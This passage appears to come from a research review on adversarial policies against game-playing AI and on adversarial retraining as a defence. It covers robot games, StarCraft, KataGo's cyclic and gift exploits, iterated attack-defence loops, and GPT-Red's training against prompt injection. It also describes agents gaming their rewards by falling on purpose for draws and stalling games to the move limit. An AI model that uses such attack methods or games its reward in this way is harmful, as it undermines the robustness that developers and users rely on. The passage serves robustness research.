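Here $V_\alpha$ and $V_\nu$ are the expected total discounted rewards of the adversary and the victim. This reward-gap attack won 98% of StarCraft games, compared with 31% for an adversary that maximised only its own reward.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for game results, but the own-reward adversary in StarCraft also received rewards for resources and kills. When Guo and colleagues removed those extra rewards, both attacks won about 98% of games.

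For the defence, victims played half of their retraining games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The table gives the percentage of games each victim won or tied against the reward-gap adversary.

| Game | Not retrained | Retrained against own-reward adversary | Retrained against reward-gap adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26 | 35 | 68 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 | 86 | 93 |
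| Sumo, humanoids | 63 | 71 | 90 |
| Sumo, ants | 97 | 91 | 98 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 4 | 89 |

The last column is a fixed-attack evaluation, because each victim faced the adversary it had been retrained against. The column before it is more informative because those victims had not trained against the reward-gap adversary, although that adversary had been trained against the original victims rather than the retrained ones. In StarCraft, the victim retrained against the own-reward adversary avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary but in only 4% against the reward-gap one. An adversary tailored to the retrained victim could presumably have done at least as well as the reward-gap one.

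Guo and colleagues concluded that developers should retrain against the strongest adversary available, since the resulting agents also coped with weaker ones. Victims retrained against the reward-gap adversary avoided defeat in 66% to 99% of games against the own-reward one. But both adversaries were trained before the victims were retrained, and Guo and colleagues trained no new one afterwards. Their results therefore support a ranking of the two as training partners, but don't show that a victim retrained against the better one would survive a new attack.

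The ant version of Sumo is a special case. Retraining hardly changed the victim's results, whatever the mix of opponents, because the problem lay in the rules of the game. Before any retraining, the victim avoided defeat in 97% of games but won only 15%, so most games were draws. The adversary had learned to exploit a rule that makes the game a draw if a player falls without touching its opponent. Both players receive −1,000 points for a draw, while a decisive game gives the winner 1,000 and the loser −1,000. The gap between the adversary's reward and the victim's is therefore −2,000 when the adversary loses and 0 when it draws, so an adversary that rarely wins does better by falling on purpose.

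Mixed retraining largely solved the problem of forgetting. In 100-game tests against regular opponents, the runner's win rate was 60% before retraining and 59% after, while the StarCraft agent's rose from 46% to 83%. Guo and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial games from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. A larger share generally made the victim more resistant to the adversary but worse against regular opponents. The best mix varied by game, but even 10% was enough to improve resistance in *You Shall Not Pass* and *Kick and Defend*.

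### Retraining against an adversary that predicts the victim

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) gives the adversary a forecast of the victim's next action. While the adversary trains, a second network, called an imitator, learns from the victim's games to copy its behaviour. The imitator's prediction becomes an extra input to the adversary's policy. In the enhanced version, the imitator also learns to make the adversary lose, so that the adversary prepares for a somewhat better opponent than the real victim.

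The enhanced attack won 72% of humanoid Sumo games, compared with 36% for the reward-gap attack and 22% for Gleave and colleagues' method. In You Shall Not Pass, it won 67%, about the same as the reward-gap attack's 68%.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen retrained victims against each type of adversary, mixed with the normal opponent. They then tested all the retrained victims against the enhanced imitation adversary. The figures below are the percentages of games the victims won outright, so they aren't directly comparable with the previous table.

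| Game | Not retrained | Retrained against Gleave-style adversary | Retrained against reward-gap adversary | Retrained against enhanced imitation adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 10 | 31 | 52 | 91 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 33 | 46 | 58 | 88 |
| Sumo, humanoids | 14 | 32 | 46 | 41 |
| Sumo, ants | 20 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Training against one attack gave some protection against others. In the first two games, training against either of the older adversaries raised the victim's win rate by 13 to 42 percentage points. But the runner trained against the Gleave-style adversary still lost more than half of its matches to the imitation adversary, and the highest scores in those two games came from victims facing the adversary they had trained against.

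Retraining with the enhanced adversary also improved play against the normal opponent in three of the four games. The kicker's win rate rose from 71% to 87% and the runner's from 62% to 72%, but the ant's fell from 44% to 33%.

The paper tests the retrained victims only against the normal opponent and the existing imitation adversary, and it doesn't train a new adversary against them. Its experiments therefore don't support the introduction's claim that the retrained victims are substantially more resilient to any adversarial policy.

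### The case for another round

Gleave and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by how their retrained runners lost. The first adversary had won by confusing the runner from a distance, but the new ones had to physically block it. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner against confusion, and that more retraining might protect it against a range of attacks. Blocking the runner is also what the opponent is supposed to do in this game. If each round of retraining forced adversaries to play more like competent opponents, retraining would be making progress even while the runner kept losing.

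However, the win rates don't show that progress, since the fresh adversaries won at least as often as the first. The change of tactics doesn't prove that confusion no longer works, either. Training rewards an adversary for winning by any means, so it may have learned tripping because that was easier. The evidence also comes from only one runner in one game.

Guo and colleagues' StarCraft results suggest that protection against confusion may not be enough. When they hid the reward-gap adversary from the victim, the victim avoided defeat in only 24% of games, compared with 98% against the own-reward adversary. The reward-gap adversary evidently had ways to win other than confusing the victim.

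Gleave and colleagues proposed continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents and training against each fixed opponent for longer. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* adopted the idea of a pool in 2022, based on the conjecture that earlier victims had faced too little variety. Simply repeating the original procedure has not been enough in Go. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a program still lost to a newly trained attack after nine rounds.

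## Did adversarial training protect the Go program KataGo?

Adversarial training protected KataGo against attacks its developer had seen, but not against new ones. In 2022, researchers found they could beat the program by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo began practising on such positions that December, and within six months it hardly ever lost to the original adversary. Over the next year, researchers trained four more adversaries against its newer networks. Each won about half of its games or more, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to outplay any human. KataGo has changed a lot since then, but nobody appears to have published similar tests of its 2025 and 2026 networks.

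### The rules of Go and how KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is dead if it is still on the board but its owner can no longer save it.

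A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In computer Go, each side then scores its stones plus any empty area that borders only its own colour. Humans usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring, but the automatic count treats every stone on the board as alive. The superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position, which stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever.

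KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead, much as in Timbers and colleagues' method, moving down from the current position until it reaches one it hasn't examined. At each position $x$ along the way, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \hat{\pi}(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

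Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average win estimate over the positions examined after move $c$, and $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the network's probability for that move. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions examined so far from $x$ and after $c$. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

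Without any search, the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022 was about as good as a top-100 European player. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December 2023 network needs at least 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the mid-2022 network with a method they call victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, a network learns from both sides' moves, which here would have taught the adversary to imitate its victim.

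On its own turns, the adversary's search chooses moves with much the same formula as KataGo's. For the victim's turns, it draws replies from the victim's own policy network, as in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero. This shortcut underestimates KataGo, because it predicts the replies of a player that doesn't search. An alternative version runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. A Go expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary had lost and found that it had missed a winning capture in four. In some of these, the shortcut had led it to predict wrongly that KataGo would leave the threatened group undefended, so it hadn't treated the capture as urgent.

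The adversary's network started from random values because the attackers had no access to KataGo's weights. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to explore for weaknesses rather than simply become a stronger Go player. However, a random player loses every game to KataGo and learns little from those losses about how to improve. Wang and colleagues partly solved this problem by keeping KataGo's extra training tasks, such as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, so that the adversary could learn about Go even while losing.

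The rest of the solution was a curriculum. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo that didn't search, and KataGo's search budget began to rise once the adversary could beat the newest network. Timbers and colleagues had only increased their victim's search.

### The passing exploit and its patch

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, apparently treating the game as won, and the adversary passed too. In the automatic count, the adversary scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for empty areas that also bordered the adversary's stones.

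Wang and colleagues reject the suggestion that KataGo lost on a technicality, which some observers suspected because a human might well pass in the same position and expect the dead stones to be removed. They had switched off KataGo's optional features for playing by human conventions, and the scoring rules were among those it had trained on most. The mistake was real but shallow. At 8 visits, the adversary won 88% of games with the version of its search that used more computation and only 15% with the version that used less.

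Wang and colleagues added a rule to block this exploit. It stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The patch had little effect on KataGo's strength. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also introduced a minor weakness in standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones, because the right choice there is to pass.

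### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against the patched program, with a curriculum that went up to 131,072 visits. The adversary won all 1,048 test games when patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits. The unpatched program lost about as often, so the patch did not cause the losses. The adversary also won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits. It still won 72% at ten million, which takes KataGo over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits.

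In one of these games, which Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary played white against the patched program at 1,600 visits. It opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, and by normal standards the group was soon dead. KataGo's stones gradually surrounded the group and formed a ring.

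From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the black ring from the outside. With white stones both inside and outside it, the ring was running out of liberties. KataGo could have saved the ring at any point before move 189 but did not, and losing it turned a huge lead into a hopeless deficit.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a novice rank of about 17 kyu. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from its game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won one game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming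 advantage.

More search helps KataGo because it can see further ahead, but the adversary learned to set traps that take longer to close. Wang and colleagues examined ten losing mistakes that KataGo made at 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions. They also examined games that the finished adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits. On average, 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. In five positions from games at one million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after one billion visits.

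### How KataGo's developer responded

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, added cyclic positions to the program's training. He selected them by hand from the adversary's games, at points where the attack was already under way, and KataGo played itself from there. He also spent several hours making contrasting examples, such as the same group with more or fewer liberties. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games involved these positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as people playing KataGo online found other kinds of cyclic positions.

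The training was meant to improve KataGo's judgement of rings without weakening its normal play. KataGo trained on positions the adversary had created, with a strong player on both sides, rather than against the adversary itself, as the retrained robots did. Tseng and colleagues point out that this uses training games more efficiently. However, it depends on people who understand the attack well enough to pick the positions.

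The defence worked gradually. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. However, these games tested only a fixed attack.

### New attacks on the defended networks

Wang and colleagues, and then Tseng and colleagues, trained new adversaries against the defended networks. The table compares their results with those of the original attack.

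| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (undefended) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 (undefended) | Cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
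| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

To attack the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues continued training the original adversary instead of starting again. It still captured rings, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner. The adversary also became more specialised, and its win rate against the undefended network at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%. Its results against the May 2023 network were still improving when they stopped the run for a conference deadline, so the method could probably do much better than 47%. The 17.5% at 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games.

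The December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a full year. Tseng and colleagues started from the adversary that had attacked the May network and trained it for several months, regularly switching its opponent to KataGo's latest version. The resulting adversary produced nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many variants of the attack from working, so the adversary specialised in one that still did.

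That variant was also hard for a human to copy. Using it, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded by making KataGo's last chance to save the ring coincide with a threat to capture other stones.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that didn't involve rings. They started another adversary from an early stage of the original training run, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. Partway through, the adversary began dragging out games until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it was learning to stall in positions it would lose if play continued, so they began counting games that reached the limit as losses. They later penalized these games more heavily than any normal defeat, after which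 the adversary stopped stalling.

The adversary then learned the "gift attack". It sets up a position where KataGo has one stone and can add another beside it, for no benefit, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would recreate the board as it was before KataGo's gift. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, which saves a large group that had been dead.

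*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies both papers, shows one such game at 512 visits. KataGo rated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would eventually have captured them. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when losing them was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 263, the adversary formed one eye at the top of the board, which made further offers there dangerous. KataGo offered two more stones at move 344. The adversary captured them and, because KataGo could not recapture, completed its second eye at move 347. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366 and decided the game.

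These gifts are hard to explain. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives a marker for every move that the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without superko. The weakness is less serious than the cyclic one because the attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more. Pelrine reproduced it only at 1 visit, and failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

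### A second round of positions

Tseng and colleagues reported both attacks to KataGo's developer, who added positions from them to the training data in February 2024. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits fell from 91% to no wins in 200 games. The cyclic adversary's results also declined faster than the original adversary's had after the first set of positions was added.

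The next attack was just as easy. Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network for little more than a quarter as long as they had spent adapting it to the December network. It learned to build larger rings. In the game shown on the website, it also connected its surrounding stones, giving them plenty of liberties, so KataGo had to look further ahead to detect the capture. The adversary was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training because playing against deeper search took increasing amounts of compute.

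This attack was also easier for a human to learn. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

The rise in the cyclic adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits, from 47% to 65% to 75% over the year, doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to exploit, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and different curricula. The adversary with the large rings was also stronger at high search. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the adversary trained against that network won 27%.

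### What KataGo gained from the defence

Adversarial training helped most clearly when KataGo used a lot of search. The undefended network lost 72% of games at ten million visits, whereas the defended networks lost at most 56% to the new adversaries at 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth as much search. The attackers also needed much more training for each further improvement against the May 2023 network than against the undefended one. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would have taken nearly nine times as much additional training as they had done.

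The May 2024 results make these gains look less secure. After 17 months of practice on cyclic positions, KataGo still lost most of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that had needed relatively little extra training. But that adversary started with everything its predecessors had learned, so an attacker without a working version of the attack would need more training.

KataGo may have had too few examples. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might make the program impractical to exploit, but a few tenths of a percent of games is too small a share to test that well. Tseng and colleagues later used an automated version in which 18% of games were against an adversary, and the program still lost to new attacks.

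David Wu doubts that examples alone will be enough. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Rings differ in size, liberties, eyes, and the number of other groups involved in the fight. These features can combine in so many ways that some unusual combination will still fool the network. The attacks of 2023 and 2024 fit this account well, since most of them were variations on the same idea.

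### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are now much weaker than KataGo's strongest ones. In May 2024, KataGo's training site announced a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues had left out of their work because it would have required changes to their software. In March 2026, the site added a strong network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. A larger network from the same contributor and the company ZhiziGo followed in April, and KataGo began using it for self-play.

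The biggest change came on 29 July 2026, when KataGo's developers released the first official version with support for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They described the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's earlier models, and began switching self-play to them in late August. KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer, although in a September update the developers blamed training problems for holding the new models back.

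In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026). KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours in the deciding game. KataGo had previously dominated professionals who received the same head start. The match gives some idea of KataGo's ordinary strength but little evidence about its resistance to cyclic attacks, because Shin won the decider by avoiding complicated fights and securing territory.

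KataGo's official ratings don't measure that resistance either, because they come from games between its own networks. Its update log mentions no change to the cyclic training positions and no tests against adversaries. The move to transformers might help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining transformer layers with KataGo's older convolutional layers defended better against the original adversary than a purely convolutional network. But a small transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained in 2024 lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits against a newly adapted cyclic adversary.

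## Can repeated rounds of attack and defence exhaust the attacks?

In Go, nine rounds of attack and defence did not exhaust the attacks. Tseng and colleagues replaced the developer's hand-picked positions with an automated loop in which a victim and an adversary take turns training against each other. Every new version of the victim beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits. Nobody appears to have published a longer run in Go since. Similar loops in a programming game and with language models have produced more robust programs without showing that the attacks run out.

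### The loop

The experiment began with the undefended June 2022 network, called $v_0$, and the original cyclic adversary, $a_0$. In each round $n$ from 1 to 9, Tseng and colleagues took two steps:

1. They copied $v_{n-1}$ and trained the copy further. It played 18% of its games against a frozen $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levelled off, and the result was $v_n$.
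2. They froze $v_n$, copied $a_{n-1}$ and trained that copy against $v_n$ by victim-play, giving the victim more visits as the adversary improved. They stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached a limit on computing power. The result was $a_n$.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's strength in ordinary play. A self-play game provides examples from both players, while a game against the adversary provides only the victim's moves, so about 90% of the training data came from self-play. In trial runs, using 80% or less self-play data often weakened the victim badly, and using 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

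KataGo's training software draws its examples at random from a sliding window of recent data. After $N$ examples in total, the window holds the latest

$$m = \frac{0.4\, m_0^{0.35}}{0.65}\left(N^{0.65} - m_0^{0.65}\right) + m_0$$

where $m_0$ is 250,000. The window grows as data accumulates, but more slowly than the data does. The June 2022 network had trained on 2.9 billion examples, so the victims started with a window of 68 million. That was large enough to hold the games from every round of defence, and $v_9$ was still learning from games against $a_0$. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the victims to remember old attacks. The adversaries trained for much longer in each round and had a smaller window, so the data from one round dropped out during the next.

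### Every victim against every adversary

Tseng and colleagues then played all the victims against all the adversaries. With 256 visits, each victim beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries play very poor Go. Every victim remained vulnerable with only 4 visits.

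The adversaries also tended to beat victims from earlier rounds, even though they no longer had the old data. The loop therefore did not go round in circles, as alternating retraining can. (In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always switches to whatever beats the opponent's last choice soon comes back to rock.)

Every adversary in the loop won by capturing a ring of its opponent's stones, but the details varied. The first kept a small living group inside the ring, and the second built a very large group there. The seventh and eighth used kos, standoffs in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth placed four stones in a diamond. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

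For a while, the attacks seemed to be running out. The first two adversaries trained against victims with up to 1,024 visits, the next two reached 256, and those of rounds 5 to 8 reached only 32, 16, 64 and 16. Some of this decline came from shorter training, but the fifth adversary trained for longer than the first two combined.

If the experiment had stopped after eight rounds, $v_8$ would have looked secure, because its own adversary did poorly when $v_8$ used 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary's training then progressed to 512 victim visits, and it could beat every victim in the series even at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues concluded that $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$ were probably no more robust than $v_9$. The adversaries trained against those three had become stuck refining a mediocre attack.

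The weak adversaries were also the training partners for the next victims. Tseng and colleagues were unsure how much a victim learns from defending against a weak attack, so fewer than nine rounds may have been useful.

### Tests with separately trained adversaries

The adversary $a_9$ had an unusual advantage because its predecessors had been trained against every earlier version of the victim. A real attacker would probably have access only to the finished program. Tseng and colleagues simulated this by training two more adversaries against $v_9$ without using any intermediate victims.

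These adversaries are also a fairer test because they have a different history and may find weaknesses that the loop never explored. The loop's own adversaries all descend from one another, so if one gets stuck, the next inherits its behaviour and the victim looks safer than it is.

One of the two, the "atari adversary", started from an early stage of the original training run, before the cyclic attack had appeared. The other, the "stalling adversary", started from the finished cyclic adversary. The table shows how both adversaries and $a_9$ did against $v_9$.

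| Adversary | $v_9$'s visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $a_9$ | 4,096 | 59% |
| $a_9$ | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% |

The atari adversary found its own cyclic attack. In Go, stones are in atari if the opponent can capture them on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It gets $v_9$ to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. $v_9$ connects the joint, which lets the adversary capture the entire ring on its next move. $v_9$ could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

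The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring much like the original. When the adversary plays black, this works only because a KataGo setting stops $v_9$ from passing in reply. Without that setting, $v_9$ could end the game at once and win on the bonus points that white receives for moving second. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different cyclic attack.

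Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than the 512 that $v_9$ had when it lost most of its games. This extra search doesn't explain the losses, because with only 64 visits both adversaries still won more than half of their games against $v_9$ at 512, and the stalling adversary did as well as it had with 600.

Two adversaries are still a small sample. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested five agents against 432 versions of one attack, each with different training settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so researchers need to tune attacks separately for each defence. Those were attacks on single agents rather than opponents in a game, but adversaries in Go are also sensitive to their training conditions. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary to beat the full-strength June 2022 network,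 starting from a copy of that network. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved.

### The loss of ordinary strength

The defence made KataGo somewhat worse at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended $v_0$ won 66% of its games against $v_9$. Tseng and colleagues estimate that $v_9$ was 107 points weaker on the Elo rating scale. The estimated rating of $v_9$, 5,017, was still far above the highest any human had reached, 3,877.

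Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss, since they used a much larger share of adversarial games than KataGo's developer did. Other changes to the training may also have contributed. To keep the software simple, they trained the victims under a single set of rules and turned off several features that add variety to KataGo's self-play, including handicap games. They don't report a control network trained with the same simplified self-play but no adversary, which would have shown how much the adversarial games and the simplifications each contributed.

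### Partial protection, or one variant behind?

There is good evidence that the loop provided some protection. Neither of the separately trained adversaries won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and both had stopped improving. By contrast, the original adversary quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high search.

The loop also improved the victims' defence against an attack they had not trained on. Tseng and colleagues tested them with the cyclic adversary that they had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. From $v_0$ to $v_4$, each victim defended better than the one before, and the adversary won only 5% of games against $v_9$. In the opposite test, $a_9$ played the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, and won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. By this comparison, the automated loop gave broader protection than the developer's hand-picked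 positions.

However, the improvement against that outside adversary stopped after $v_4$. The victims may have had little left to learn from more rounds. But the plateau came at about the time the loop's own adversaries began to struggle, so the later victims may instead have stopped improving because their opponents were worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The victims also learned to beat earlier adversaries but not the latest one. $v_9$ could beat $a_0$ to $a_8$ but lost most of its games to $a_9$ at 4,096 visits, even though $a_9$ had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer suggests that once an adversary has found one or two cyclic positions that work, training gives it little incentive to find others. Each round therefore teaches the victim about a small and rather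 arbitrary part of a very large set of positions.

On balance, $v_9$ was safer against an attacker who started late and had a modest budget. Its low loss rates at high search are weaker evidence than they seem, because training progress in Go is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred days of processor time, then suddenly found the strategy that also worked at high search. With more training, the atari adversary might have made a similar jump or never improved again.

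Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think that repeated training could work on a larger scale, because a victim quickly learns to resist any fixed attack. A large enough collection of attacks might therefore leave nothing for a new adversary to find. The obstacle was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. To produce examples with less computing power, they suggest latent adversarial training, in which the attacker directly disturbs the numbers inside the victim's network instead of searching for a sequence of moves that has the same effect.

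Their argument assumes that examples of some attacks will eventually protect against the rest. The improvement up to $v_4$ partly supports this assumption, but the plateau afterwards is evidence against it.

### Attempts since 2025

One of the clearest recent tests of a longer loop uses Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify the programs. In each round, the model produced many variants, and the researchers kept the one that did best in a battle against the winners of all previous rounds. They repeated this from 96 different starting programs.

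A program that had evolved against only one opponent was usually a specialist, and on average it beat or tied with 27.9% of a set of human-written programs. Over successive rounds, the winners became more general and did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. When Kumar and colleagues made each new program face up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. This fits the Go experiment, in which the victims kept learning from old games and did not fall into cycles.

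The programs' behaviour also changed less from round to round, which could mean the loop was approaching a stable strategy. But the trend Kumar and colleagues fitted to the data implies full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Their test used existing human-written programs, not new ones evolved to beat the final winner, so it measures general strength better than resistance to a determined attacker.

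Other recent work also warns against training only on the latest opponent. *PoolFlip* (2025), which studies a game about defending a computer system, finds that defenders trained by a sequence of best responses cope less well with unfamiliar attackers because they adapt too closely to particular opponents. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) tests strategies written by language models against an attacker that keeps adapting to a frozen target, and reports that revising a strategy over several rounds was not enough to make it robust.

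The largest loop so far trained language models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system will read. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained alongside a varied group of defenders. The training used about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths made it search for each one's weaknesses.

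Later versions of the attacker were better at beating earlier defenders, as with the adversaries in Go. The defenders also became more robust on tests outside their training. OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in a simulated red-teaming exercise that was not part of this training.

That exercise was harder than replaying old attacks, since GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, see the response and revise it. But Wallace and colleagues measured GPT-Red's success without first training it further against the finished GPT-5.6.

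## Why do defences fail against new adversaries?

Defences seem to fail mainly because a network learns to handle the attacks it has practised against without learning the general idea behind them. This explanation fits the evidence from Go well, but what the networks learn instead is still conjecture. The robot experiments support a related explanation, that victims rely on cues their opponents can manipulate. Unfamiliar situations can't fully explain the losses, because an opponent that moves at random also creates unfamiliar situations but rarely wins. Changing the type of network affects how vulnerable a program is but has not removed the weakness.

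### Unfamiliar situations

Training prepares a network only for situations like those in its training data, so an adversary might win by creating different ones. Retraining would then cover some of these new situations, but not all of them.

Gleave and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2019 by recording the activations of their robot victims. At each timestep they took 64 numbers from each of two layers of the policy network, which gave a list $x$ of 128 numbers. They gathered 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent, then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the data from one normal opponent:

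$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

The model represents the activations as 20 overlapping clouds of points, where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cloud $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes its shape and $w_k$ is its share of the data. A low $p(x)$ means the network is in a state that rarely or never occurred against the normal opponent.

The adversaries produced the least likely activations of any opponent. Most other normal opponents produced activations almost as likely as new data from the original opponent. Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. On the map for one Kick and Defend victim, the adversary's points were clearly separate from the normal opponent's and more widely scattered.

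However, activations against the random opponent were only slightly more likely than those against the adversary. The random opponent almost never won in Sumo or You Shall Not Pass, and neither did the motionless one, which suggests that unusual activations alone weren't enough to make a victim lose. Unfamiliarity could explain many of the victim's losses only in Kick and Defend, where both opponents did much better. In humanoid Sumo, even the other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random one's, so the likelihood of activations can't reliably distinguish an attack from an ordinary change of opponent.

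Unfamiliarity explains the failure in Go only if "unfamiliar" is defined very narrowly. By May 2024, KataGo had practised on ring positions for 17 months, and it still lost to a larger ring. Whether a larger ring counts as unfamiliar depends on how the network represents rings.

### Cues the opponent can manipulate

A victim may also lose because it responds to information that its opponent controls. Gleave and colleagues tested this in You Shall Not Pass by blinding the runner to its opponent. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observations with fixed values typical of the start of a game, without retraining the runner or changing the adversary.

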